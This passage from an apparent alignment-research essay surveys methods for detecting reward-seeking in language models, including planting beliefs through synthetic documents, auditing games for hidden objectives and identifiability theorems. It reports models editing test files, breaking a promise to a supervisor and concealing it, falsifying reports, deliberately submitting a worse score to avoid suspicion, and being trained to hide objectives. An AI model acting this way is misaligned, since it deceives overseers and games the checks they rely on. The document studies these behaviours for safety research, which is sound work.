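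They use the separate reward function to look for reward hacking. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the reward into many features, and a language model labels each one from the texts that activate it most. For a model with a bias towards long answers, 22 suspicious features fell into four groups: verbose elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. The method first needs about 100 to 500 examples of the hacking being looked for, so it is of limited use against kinds that nobody has anticipated.

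### Inferring values from one model's choices

A researcher can avoid comparing models by studying how a single model chooses among known options. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does this for agents whose actions have predictable results. It gives each state a value that is linear in the model's internal features, applies the Boltzmann rule to the states the available actions lead to, and fits the weights to the agent's choices. These weights can reflect goals the model had before tuning, but the features they apply to are still unnamed.

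*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a few named values. Language models read about someone who has, for example, baked a cake, and about a speaker who privately rates it from one to five stars. They then choose what the speaker would say from eight options, which are four descriptions and their negations. The total value of an option is

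U = ω_inf × informativeness + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × self-presentation

Self-presentation is how well the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. Murthy and colleagues apply the Boltzmann rule to these values, then sample from the posterior over the weights using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method can preserve the correlations that Bou and colleagues' approximation discards.

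On held-out choices, the inferred weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. Random weights are a weak baseline. In a better test, the researchers instructed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative or to be kind, and the weights moved in the expected directions. This is evidence that the weights measure something close to what their names suggest.

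Murthy and colleagues also followed eight training runs on open models and found that the weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model appeared to affect the final weights more than the feedback data or training algorithm did. The analysis can only divide a model's choices among the three values in the formula, so if a model chose its words to please a grader, the method would probably count that as kindness or self-presentation.

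## Separating reward-seeking from intended behaviour by changing the model's beliefs

On tasks where the grader rewards what the user wants, "serves the user" and "serves the grader" predict the same behaviour, so more observation can't separate them. The earlier coding example therefore used tasks where the grader rewarded something else, but it assumed that the model knew what the user wanted and what the grader rewarded. The two hypotheses make different predictions only when the model believes that the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. If a faulty test rewards leaving a bug in place and the model hasn't noticed the fault, both hypotheses predict that it will fix the bug.

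Researchers rarely know what a model believes about its grader, but they can try to change those beliefs. Højmark and colleagues keep the tasks fixed and change what the model thinks the grader rewards. If the model's behaviour follows the new belief even against the wishes of users or developers, they count that as reward-seeking. In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, a machine can find a person's reward by choosing the tasks.

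### Stating the preference in the prompt

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to write the new claim into the prompt. In one test, a user asks for a random odd number, but the request comes with a block of data that mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. The o3 checkpoints in this research come from a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training, so they may behave quite differently from the released o3.

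A prompt like that can expose reward-seeking, but it also looks like a test. Højmark and colleagues show hand-picked transcripts in which a model either follows the user's preference because it expects graders to reward that, or decides that the stated grader is a trap and obeys OpenAI's leadership instead. A researcher who saw only the answers would conclude that the model wasn't seeking reward in either case. That would be wrong in at least the first case, where the model was trying to please the graders it imagined behind the test. Reasoning about oversight from outside the task's scenario is called metagaming. It differs from reward-seeking because a model can think about its graders at length and then ignore them.

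The researchers also ran a systematic version with short Python tasks. One prompt stated that the grader preferred one coding style and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, and a matching prompt swapped these preferences. Models often ignored these statements unless they were also instructed to think about the preferences. With that instruction, an early and a late o3 checkpoint both tended to follow the grader's preference, but it was unclear which did so more. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, swapping the preferences of the grader and users changed behaviour by 56 percentage points at the early checkpoint and 69 at the late one. Swapping those of the grader and leadership changed it by 50 and 48 points. When the conflict appeared in the system or developer message, the swaps changed the early checkpoint's behaviour more.

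Højmark and colleagues treat this as a failure of the method, partly because they expected reward-seeking to rise during training. That reason alone would be circular, since the test was meant to find out whether reward-seeking rises. A better reason is that one added line can reverse the sign of the measurement, which makes it a poor way to rank models. When the conflict was in the user's message, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that did have safety training, sided with the grader by 19 points in one pairing and 40 in the other. After the researchers added a line that tends to make models think about whether a task is a test, it sided against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

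### Planting the belief with documents

Synthetic document finetuning changes a model's belief by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, that treat some claim as true. When the model later works on a task, the prompt doesn't mention the claim, so there is no staged conflict for the model to notice.

Højmark and colleagues mostly planted claims about coding style choices that have no correct answer. A Python programmer can build a list with a compact one-line "comprehension" or an ordinary loop, put text in single or double quotes, and write code that handles errors or stops when one occurs. The documents attribute a preference for one option to one of four sources: the OpenAI grader that scores code in training, the users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional EU law on code clarity. The EU law serves as a control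 because it should have little influence on a coding model.

For each party and preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The documents describe what the party wants but never show AI models acting on it, because the trained model might imitate such examples. The usual method also puts a marker at the start of each document and mixes in some ordinary text, which keeps a model from bringing up the planted facts where they are irrelevant. The researchers dropped both because, in early experiments, the model often failed to recall the facts during coding tasks, where it needed them.

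### Belief transfer

The first experiments planted one party's preference at a time and failed. The researchers had trained some models to please a known party, so they could check whether documents about that party had the largest effect. But the effect was about the same whichever party the documents described, and the models' written reasoning showed why. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

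Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It may partly be a side effect of the documents, but it can also be reasonable. A model that optimises for serving users might infer from a grader's preference for comprehensions that users like them too. It would then write more comprehensions without optimising for the grader's approval.

The remedy is to plant opposite preferences for two parties. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The researchers match the number and length of the documents about each party, then give both copies the same tasks. This is contrastive synthetic document finetuning. If R₁ is the share of solutions with comprehensions from the copy that thinks the grader wants them, and R₂ is the share from the other copy, then

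gap = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

Each term is the log-odds that a solution uses a comprehension. A positive gap means that behaviour followed the grader more than the rival party. Log-odds make it easier to compare styles the model uses often with styles it rarely uses. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by about 1.5, and so does a rise from 98% to 98.7%, though the second is only 0.7 percentage points. To avoid infinite values when a rate is 0% or 100%, the researchers add one imaginary solution of each kind before calculating the rate.

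As a simplification, suppose that believing the grader wants comprehensions adds g to the log-odds that the model uses them, and believing it wants loops subtracts g. Beliefs about what users want have the same effect with size u. If the documents describe only the grader, and the model assumes that users agree with it, the gap in log-odds between a model told that the grader wants comprehensions and one told that it wants loops is 2(g + u). This gap is 2 for both a pure reward-seeker (g = 1, u = 0) and a model that serves only users (g = 0, u = 1). If the documents instead give the grader and users opposite preferences, the gap is 2(g − u), which is 2 for the reward-seeker and −2 for the model that serves users. Any general liking for comprehensions cancels out. But a gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or that it gives them equal weight, so the gap measures only their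 relative influence.

### Models trained to please a known party

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They instructed the model to act for one party in simulated workplaces where the parties disagreed, and kept the runs where it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that party looked like its own goal, and trained on the results. When asked directly whom they optimised for, the grader version named the grader 99% of the time, the leadership version leadership 94%, and the user version users 82%.

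On short Python tasks, the measured gaps favoured the right party in every case. For the grader version, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the rate of comprehensions by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method also identified the targets of the grader and leadership versions, but for the user version the average gap slightly favoured the grader over the user.

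Højmark and colleagues blame the user version for this, not the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, earlier attempts at a user version often reverted to OpenAI's rules about whose instructions take priority, and more varied training data reduced the problem. Compared with the original model, the user version's gaps did move towards the user on all four sets of tasks.

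These explanations are plausible, but the researchers could offer them only because they already knew the right answer. Before the document training, the user version had acted on the user's preference in 72% of held-out conflicts, more often than either of the other versions followed its own target. With an unfamiliar model, the researchers would have taken the same measurements as evidence that the grader mattered slightly more than the user on most tasks. The sign of a single gap is therefore weak evidence of whom a model serves. A change in the gap between two versions of a model is more informative, because any bias in the documents should affect both versions.

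The document training also weakened the preference it was meant to help measure. Across the three versions, the share of actions that matched the target party fell from about 70% to between 37% and 46%. The target party was still about three times as influential as either rival, so the direction of the preference did not change. The versions also learned their preferences from fairly little training on examples, and a preference formed over a long reinforcement learning run might respond differently to the documents.

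### Models that learned to cheat on tests

In a second check, Højmark and colleagues used models they had not trained themselves. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded passing coding tests. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. This could be a narrow habit, so it was unclear whether the models would also have a broader tendency to pursue what graders reward.

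On short Python tasks, the mean shift towards the grader's preference between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. This fits Redwood's impression that the gpt-oss-120b version had learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more explicitly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a habit of editing tests would not explain why the models became more responsive to the grader's preference.

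This is the best evidence that the method can compare models, because it compares a model with a retrained version of itself. It is less convincing as a measure of the cheating versions as they were before the document training. After that training, the gpt-oss-120b version edited test files in only 2% of runs, no more than the original model did. It still cheated by writing code that passed a deliberately impossible test in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original model.

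### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from the o3 run. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three coding styles and two directions. The copies worked on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but for this part of the study the researchers looked only at coding style.

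Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over users, leadership and EU law grew during training. In each case, the estimated probability that the gap grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints was 1.000 after rounding. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, although users probably gained a little on EU law (probability 0.980). These smaller changes are little evidence against the possibility that later checkpoints became more responsive to any authority in the documents, because equal increases would cancel out. But equal increases would not have widened the grader's gap either, so they cannot alone explain its growth.

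The rise was clear on the short Python tasks, but on a set of longer programming exercises the probabilities were only 0.60 to 0.81. On coding tasks with a moral dilemma, the gap between the grader and users more likely fell than rose. The probabilities account only for chance variation in the sampled solutions, because each rate comes from one round of document training. When the researchers repeated one round five times on a smaller model, the final rates were within 4 points of one another. However, any two of those rounds shared more than 80% of their documents, so entirely new documents might produce more variation.

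Coding style has no ethical importance, so the researchers also planted beliefs about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model needs administrator rights to finish a programming task. To get them, it must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool.

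| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The odds of breaking the promise differed by a factor of about 2 between the early copies and about 68 between the late ones. In one transcript, a late copy recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, and worked out that the grader would run the tests. It then made the promise and broke it without telling the supervisor. The gap also grew from small early in training to large later in a second scenario, in which the model can avoid bad consequences only by falsifying regulatory reports.

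The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before any document training, so believing that the grader rewards completion did not make it much less honest. The opposite belief had a much larger effect, making the model keep its promise nearly every time. The model could therefore behave honestly, but whether it did depended on what it thought the grader would reward. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents greatly reduced promise-breaking, probably because they made the model think about honesty in general.

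These results all come from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short tasks, so they don't show how often these checkpoints would side with a grader during longer work such as a week-long research project.

### Other explanations for the rise

A later checkpoint may follow the grader more because it recalls the documents better. All four checkpoints answered almost perfectly when Højmark and colleagues asked them directly what the grader preferred, but the late checkpoint mentioned the planted preferences more often while coding. Among the fifth of solutions with the longest reasoning on the ten tasks with an ethical conflict, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11%.

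The researchers repeated the analysis using only solutions whose reasoning recalled a planted preference correctly. The average gap still grew for all three pairs that included the grader, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's solutions on any of the ten tasks, and none on several. It may also select for the behaviour under study, since a model that optimises for its grader's approval is more likely to mention the grader. The result is therefore helpful but not conclusive. The gap also grew when the researchers compared solutions with reasoning of similar length, or measured the gap in percentage points instead of log-odds.

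A more serious complication is that the o3 checkpoints hardly ever mentioned what users, leadership or EU law preferred. In one transcript, a late checkpoint used single quotes because it remembered that the grader liked them, and it never mentioned the leadership's preference for double quotes. It may not have chosen the grader over the leadership, because only one preference came to mind. Thinking of the grader first is arguably part of reward-seeking, since the definition requires the model to represent its grader. But a reminder might change the behaviour of a model that forgets its developers' wishes, and would not change that of a model that knowingly overrides them. The gap can't distinguish these cases. The transcript about the broken promise is clearer because the model recalled both sides.

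A model's objective can lead it to answer recall questions wrongly even when it remembers what the documents said. After training on documents that gave the EU law and the leadership opposing preferences, the version of gpt-oss-120b that aimed to please leadership correctly stated the law's preference only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone, it was right every time. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then gave the leadership's, reasoning that this was what the leadership would want it to say. Asking a model what it believes is therefore an imperfect check on whether the documents changed its beliefs.

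The documents may also differ in unnoticed ways. For example, claims that a grader checks quotation marks may be more believable than claims that a company's leadership cares about them. When asked to rate the documents' realism out of 20, the late checkpoint gave scores about 0.2 to 0.9 points lower than the early one, with no clear bias towards any party. This is weak evidence, as the researchers admit, because a rating given on request may not reflect how strongly training instils a belief.

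### How far the documents can be trusted

The method works only if the documents change the intended belief and little else. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested how deep planted beliefs were by looking at how they affected later training. They trained the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers. The model then described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating.

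A model that really held this belief should have been able to learn to cheat without concluding that it was a bad actor. But after reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Its four training runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of behaviour such as blackmail and framing a colleague, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable did prevent the misalignment.

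Jose and Stastny suggest that documents work well for adding new associations and badly for overriding old ones. In a further experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views made models adopt those views once the models had learned to cheat. It should therefore be fairly easy to teach a model that a grader prefers a certain style of quotation mark. The honesty documents may work less well, because a model probably already has views about whether graders reward honesty. The documents also need to do less in contrastive finetuning, because the belief only has to affect behaviour on the next task and doesn't have to survive further training.

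Training on planted documents can also have side effects. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) found that it often damaged a model's reasoning on alignment tests but barely changed its scores on capability tests, so an ordinary benchmark would not reveal the problem. It also tended to weaken reward-seeking in a gpt-oss-120b model that Redwood Research had trained to seek reward, and the model's behaviour fluctuated as the document training went on. They therefore treat the effect of planted documents as a lower bound. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may lack the disposition, or the documents may have failed to convince it. Højmark and colleagues face the same difficulty, because they revised their documents and training recipe many times before the results became reliable.

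More capable models might also recognise the documents as fake. The researchers, with help from language models, searched about 80,000 of the coding transcripts for signs of suspicion and found one case, in which a cheating model wondered whether the information about graders was a red herring. The search could not detect doubts that a model didn't write down. In the discussion beneath Højmark and colleagues' post, one of the researchers thought that false documents might stop working on models with a more coherent picture of the world, and that developers could probably train current models to spot false facts.

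### Stated reasoning and internal activity

Developers have also looked for reward-seeking without planting beliefs, and they report their evidence in the system cards published alongside new models. Højmark and colleagues summarise a case from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work accordingly.

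Reasoning this explicit is hard to explain as a habit, but counting such passages is a poor way to compare models. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints both reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and 39% to 42% of their final actions appeared to target a grader. By these measures, the model barely changed during training, but the late checkpoint searched for grading files more often and did more metagaming. Højmark and colleagues suspect that long speculation about what a test is for obscures the link between reasoning and action.

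Researchers can also look for thoughts about graders in a model's internal activity. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of this kind found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) used a tool that describes internal activity in words and checked its findings with probes, according to passages from the models' card that a reader quoted beneath Højmark and colleagues' post. Anthropic reported that grader awareness was most common in coding tasks that were easy to exploit. Usually it seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but in some cases the model appeared to be acting to satisfy the grader. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, found no grader awareness.

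A model can detect that it is being graded without optimising for the grade. Anthropic therefore also suppressed the internal pattern associated with grader awareness. The model showed fewer of the habits that graders reward, and its training reward fell. Most of the affected habits concerned style or presentation, and the researchers saw no large increase in misbehaviour. When they made the training tasks look more like real use, some of the same habits changed even though grader awareness fell only modestly, so grader awareness can't be the only cause.

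Like the planted documents, this experiment changes something inside the model and measures the effect on behaviour. It reduces how much the model thinks about a grader, whereas the documents change what the model thinks the grader wants. Only the documents can show whether a model would become dishonest for a grader that rewarded dishonesty, but suppressing a pattern inside the model avoids the risk that a clever model will recognise the documents as false. The two lines of work used different models, and both found that models pay more attention to grading as training goes on, so the o3 trend is less likely to be an artefact of the documents.

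### Using the measured rates as likelihoods

Højmark and colleagues estimated and compared rates of behaviour rather than weighting hypotheses about a model's objective, so the regret and mistake bounds in earlier sections do not apply to their results. But a researcher could use the rates from one model as predictions about another.

Suppose that someone wants to test a new model in the promise-breaking scenario. "Follows the grader" could borrow the late o3 checkpoint's rates, 87% for the copy that thinks the grader rewards completion and 9% for the other copy. "Follows leadership" would swap them. If the new model breaks its promise in one run of the first copy and keeps it in one run of the second, the likelihood ratio in favour of the grader is

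(0.87/0.09) × (0.91/0.13) = 68

The natural logarithm of 68 is 4.2, the same as the gap in log-odds. The gap is therefore the weight of evidence that one such pair of runs would provide between these two opposite hypotheses. If the new model breaks its promise in both runs, the likelihood ratio is (0.87/0.09) × (0.09/0.87) = 1, so the runs provide no evidence about whom the model is lying for.

Now suppose the new model behaves like the early o3 checkpoint, breaking its promise in 10 of 25 runs of the first copy and 6 of 25 runs of the second. The table adds two hypotheses and gives all four equal prior weight.

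| Hypothesis | Predicted rates of promise-breaking | Log loss over 50 runs | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 87% and 9% | 48.2 | 0.0000003 |
| Follows leadership | 9% and 87% | 65.1 | Below 10^−13 |
| Leans towards the grader | 60% and 40% | 34.1 | 0.48 |
| Unaffected by these beliefs | 48% and 48% | 34.0 | 0.52 |

Without the third hypothesis, "unaffected" would get nearly all the weight, even though the model broke its promise more often when it thought the grader would approve. Reward-seeking is a matter of degree, so the hypothesis space needs to include intermediate degrees of it, as well as different overall rates of promise-breaking. The last two hypotheses predict an overall rate of about 50%, but the actual rate is 32%, and this error hides the difference between the copies. With 300 runs of each copy at the same rates, predictions of 40% and 24% would have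 a log loss 8.9 nats lower than a prediction of 32% for both. These predictions are taken from the data they are tested on, so a fair test would need to fix them beforehand or average over many possible rates.

Multiplying likelihoods over hundreds of runs would also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the runs of one copy depend on the same documents and round of training. If the documents about the grader were more persuasive, every run would lean the same way. The weights on the hypotheses would then become extreme, even though the researcher had learned little about the original model. A more cautious researcher would treat each trained copy as roughly one observation and use new documents for each.

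Even then, "follows the grader" would cover several objectives that this experiment can't tell apart, including valuing approval for its own sake, wanting it as a means to something else, and wanting to be deployed, as some of Redwood Research's fitness-seekers do. To separate valuing approval for its own sake from the other two, the documents would have to change a different belief, for instance by saying that the grader's scores no longer affect training or release. Only a model that values approval for its own sake would then have a reason to keep pleasing the grader.

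## What accurate prediction does not establish

An observer with low regret has predicted almost as well as the best hypothesis on the list, but may still be wrong about what the model optimises. A different objective may predict the same behaviour, or the true objective may be missing from the list. The model may also change its behaviour in a situation that hasn't arisen yet, or optimise different objectives in different situations.

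### Different rewards, same behaviour

The perverse twin changes the objective and the decision rule together. Ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the decision rule. Suppose an agent at an entrance can leave for a reward of 5 or enter a room that contains a coin. Once inside, it can take the coin for a reward of 10 or walk out with nothing, and both choices end the episode. The agent multiplies a reward by a discount rate, γ, for each step it waits. With γ = 0.9, entering the room is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

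Potential shaping turns one reward function into another. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which must be 0 once the episode is over. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ becomes

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The table shows the result when the room has a potential of 10 and the entrance has a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
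| Leave from the entrance | 5 | 5 |
| Enter the room | 0 | 9 |
| Take the coin | 10 | 0 |
| Walk out of the room without the coin | 0 | −10 |

The original rewards make the coin the agent's goal. The shaped rewards make entering the room the goal, give nothing for taking the coin, and penalise walking out without it. Under both, entering is worth 9 in total and leaving is worth 5, while taking the coin is worth 10 more than walking out. A Boltzmann agent's probabilities depend only on these differences, so it behaves identically under both reward functions, as does an optimal agent.

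Building new rooms wouldn't separate the original rewards from the shaped ones, because potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit Ng and colleagues with proving this in 1999. It would help to make the agent less patient, since at γ = 0.4 entering is worth only 4 under the original rewards, so the agent leaves, but it is still worth 9 under the shaped ones.

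Skalse and colleagues worked out what an observer can't learn about the rewards in a fixed environment, even with unlimited data.

| What the observer sees | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann policy with known β | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action |
| Sample runs of that Boltzmann policy | The same, plus all rewards in situations the agent can't reach |
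| A judge's noisy choices between any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible events |

Moving reward between outcomes is more dangerous than potential shaping. Suppose a coding model can submit its work to a queue that sends half of all submissions to a user and half to an automated grader. Submitting is worth 5 on average to a model that values reaching the user at 10 and the grader at 0, and also to a second model with those values reversed. If the developers later send 90% of submissions to users, submitting becomes worth 9 to the first model and 1 to the second. If both models also had an alternative worth 3, the first would submit and the second wouldn't.

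Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Some actions' outcomes may have different probabilities in the new environment. For any average rewards assigned to those actions there, some reward function produces exactly those averages and still fits all the behaviour in the old environment. The result requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, not only on the situation and the action, because it relies on moving reward between outcomes.

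The best remedy is to collect data from several environments. If the observer also knows β and the value of the alternative, they can infer from the model's choices at both queue settings that submitting is worth 5 at one and 9 at the other. Only values of 10 for the user and 0 for the grader fit both. But these theorems assume that the observer has the right decision rule, and Skalse and colleagues left the consequences of a wrong one to later work.

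### Training that can't tell two goals apart

The same ambiguity affects which objective a model learns. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define when this becomes dangerous. Let U be the objective that developers reward and Ũ a rival. Goal-environment ambiguity means that U and Ũ have the same optimal policies under every distribution of situations in training. Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under some distribution, every optimal policy for Ũ does very badly by U's standard. The definition gives no numerical threshold for "very badly". In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "move right" meet both conditions.

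One of their examples is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. If every label in training is right, a model that reports whether the code is correct earns the same reward as one that reports what the engineer would conclude. The two models give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer would make mistakes anywhere outside training, training may produce the model that simulates the engineer, even though all the feedback was correct. They assume that the training method doesn't favour any of the models that behave optimally in training over the others. The conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption, and it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the simulator. Real training methods have inductive biases, which could make that outcome more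 or less likely.

A second theorem shows that when training labels contain mistakes with a learnable pattern, every model that is optimal under all distributions simulates the engineer, because reporting the truth would lose reward. The proof applies to almost all environments with a single decision that affects only its own reward, so it does not cover a coding agent that edits files over hundreds of steps. The framework also assumes that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables.

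Testers have more options than these theorems assume. They can plant a subtle bug, so that they know the right answer while the evidence available to the model suggests that the engineer would miss it. They can also study the model's internal activity, because the impossibility result applies to training that depends only on behaviour. A developer who only wants to predict the model's behaviour does not need to distinguish two objectives that agree in every situation the model will ever meet, but nobody can list all those situations in advance.

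### When the true objective is missing from the list

Low regret is of little use if every hypothesis on the list is poor. In a discussion with Paul Christiano about regret bounds for training AI systems, the AI alignment writer Wei Dai argued that someone also has to show that the list contains a good hypothesis, and Christiano agreed. The hope was to argue that an AI able to do something impactful could also do the subtasks needed to do it safely. That argument concerns what a system can learn to do, and gives no reason to think that the right account of a model's objective is on the list.

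Even if every hypothesis is wrong, Bayes' rule still favours one of them. Each task changes the log-odds between two hypotheses by the difference between their log losses. Over many independent tasks of the same kind, the average change per task approaches the difference between their KL divergences from the model's true behaviour. The posterior probability therefore concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, which predicts best on the tested tasks but may describe an objective that is nothing like the model's.

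The result is worse when two wrong hypotheses are equally good. Suppose the observer of the coding model forgets to include "indifferent", and the model chooses between the user and the grader by coin toss. "Serves the user" and "serves the grader" are then equally wrong, so sensible weights would stay near one half. Instead, each choice multiplies or divides the odds between them by 9. After 1,000 conflicts, there is a 92% chance that the odds are at least 6,561 to 1 in favour of one of them. Weighting the two hypotheses equally would give the correct prediction of 50%, but the weights move away from equality because Bayes' rule is applied as if one of the two were true.

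The observer can detect this error by looking at total loss as well as regret. Over the 1,000 tasks, the better of the two hypotheses would typically have a total loss between 1,100 and 1,200 nats, while a predictor that only counts past choices would have a loss of about 696. When this simple a predictor does much better than every hypothesis on the list, the list is missing something. But this check can't reveal an unlisted objective that leads to the same choices as a listed one. For example, a model that wants to be deployed can make the choices that "serves the grader" predicts.

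### Searching for an unlisted objective

Researchers can practise finding unlisted objectives on models whose objective someone else knows. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and gave it to four teams who didn't know what was wrong with it. The planted objective was to get high scores from the reward models used in training.

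The trainers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They taught the model about all 52 through documents but trained it to exploit only 47. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. A set of 47 separate habits wouldn't explain that, so the trainers could be fairly confident about the model's objective. They also trained the model not to admit to that objective.

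After a period of open investigation, the teams learned about one of the 52 behaviours. They had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data gave the right explanation and identified the 52 errors by finding the few documents that described them. In the fastest team, one researcher found these documents in 90 minutes by searching the features of a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed.

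Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real model's training data may contain no small set of documents that explains the problem. The sparse autoencoder's success was also less impressive because an ordinary search of the data for text about badly behaved AI worked equally well. The autoencoder did help with the harder question of why the model added chocolate to a recipe. Features about reward models' errors were active while it did so, and switching them on and off showed that they helped cause the behaviour. A text search that started from the recipe found only more recipes.

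*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* points out that human teams can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, and that there are too few experts for reliable statistics. Researchers have therefore automated the auditor. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring a country or opposing AI regulation. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

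At least one of the agent's ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. The best extra tool, which had another model write many pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The gain came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. It was modest for models that had learned from example conversations, and it largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. These figures overstate how well an auditor would do with an unfamiliar model, because the auditor wouldn't know which of the ten guesses was right.

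An audit can also fail because the trainers didn't plant the behaviour properly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models against a control, the smaller open-weight model Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the control. Seven passed, and the paper's own auditing method worked on all of them.

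Finding a model's behaviours is easier than finding the objective behind them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of additional weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. With this tool, the auditing agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs. On a replica of the model from Anthropic's game, the tool revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but the model never stated that it was trying to please reward models. This may be because the researchers had trained the tool to report one behaviour per model. A researcher would still have to work out what the 16 behaviours had in common, turn that into a hypothesis, and test it on new cases.

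### Hypotheses that go wrong late

Some hypotheses predict good behaviour until a particular moment. Suppose an observer gives 99% weight to "always serves the user" and 1% to "serves the user until it gains access to the payment system, then steals". After 10,000 tasks without such access, the second hypothesis still has a weight of 1%, because both hypotheses have predicted the model's behaviour equally well. If the model then gets access and steals, the observer's log loss on that task is about −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. The mixture's regret bound against the second hypothesis is also 4.6 nats, so the guarantee still holds after the theft.

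The problem also arises outside Bayesian mixtures. For the earlier class of hypotheses in which the model sabotages one unknown task, the observer makes at most one mistake, but that mistake is failing to predict the sabotage. In the exchange with Christiano, Dai pointed out that if a bound allows 1,000 more mistakes than a system has made so far, the next 1,000 answers could all be wrong. Christiano replied that good average performance is enough for repeatable work, such as running many tests of another model, but accepted that a system could perform arbitrarily badly after deployment until it received corrective data, which usually comes too late if the failure is catastrophic.

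Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that asks for help instead of risking such a mistake. It imitates a demonstrator, such as a human expert, in an environment that never resets. It acts on its own predictions, so a wrong prediction can do direct harm. At each step, the learner does the following:

1. It weights its hypotheses about the demonstrator by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
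2. It ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives to that action.
4. It uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

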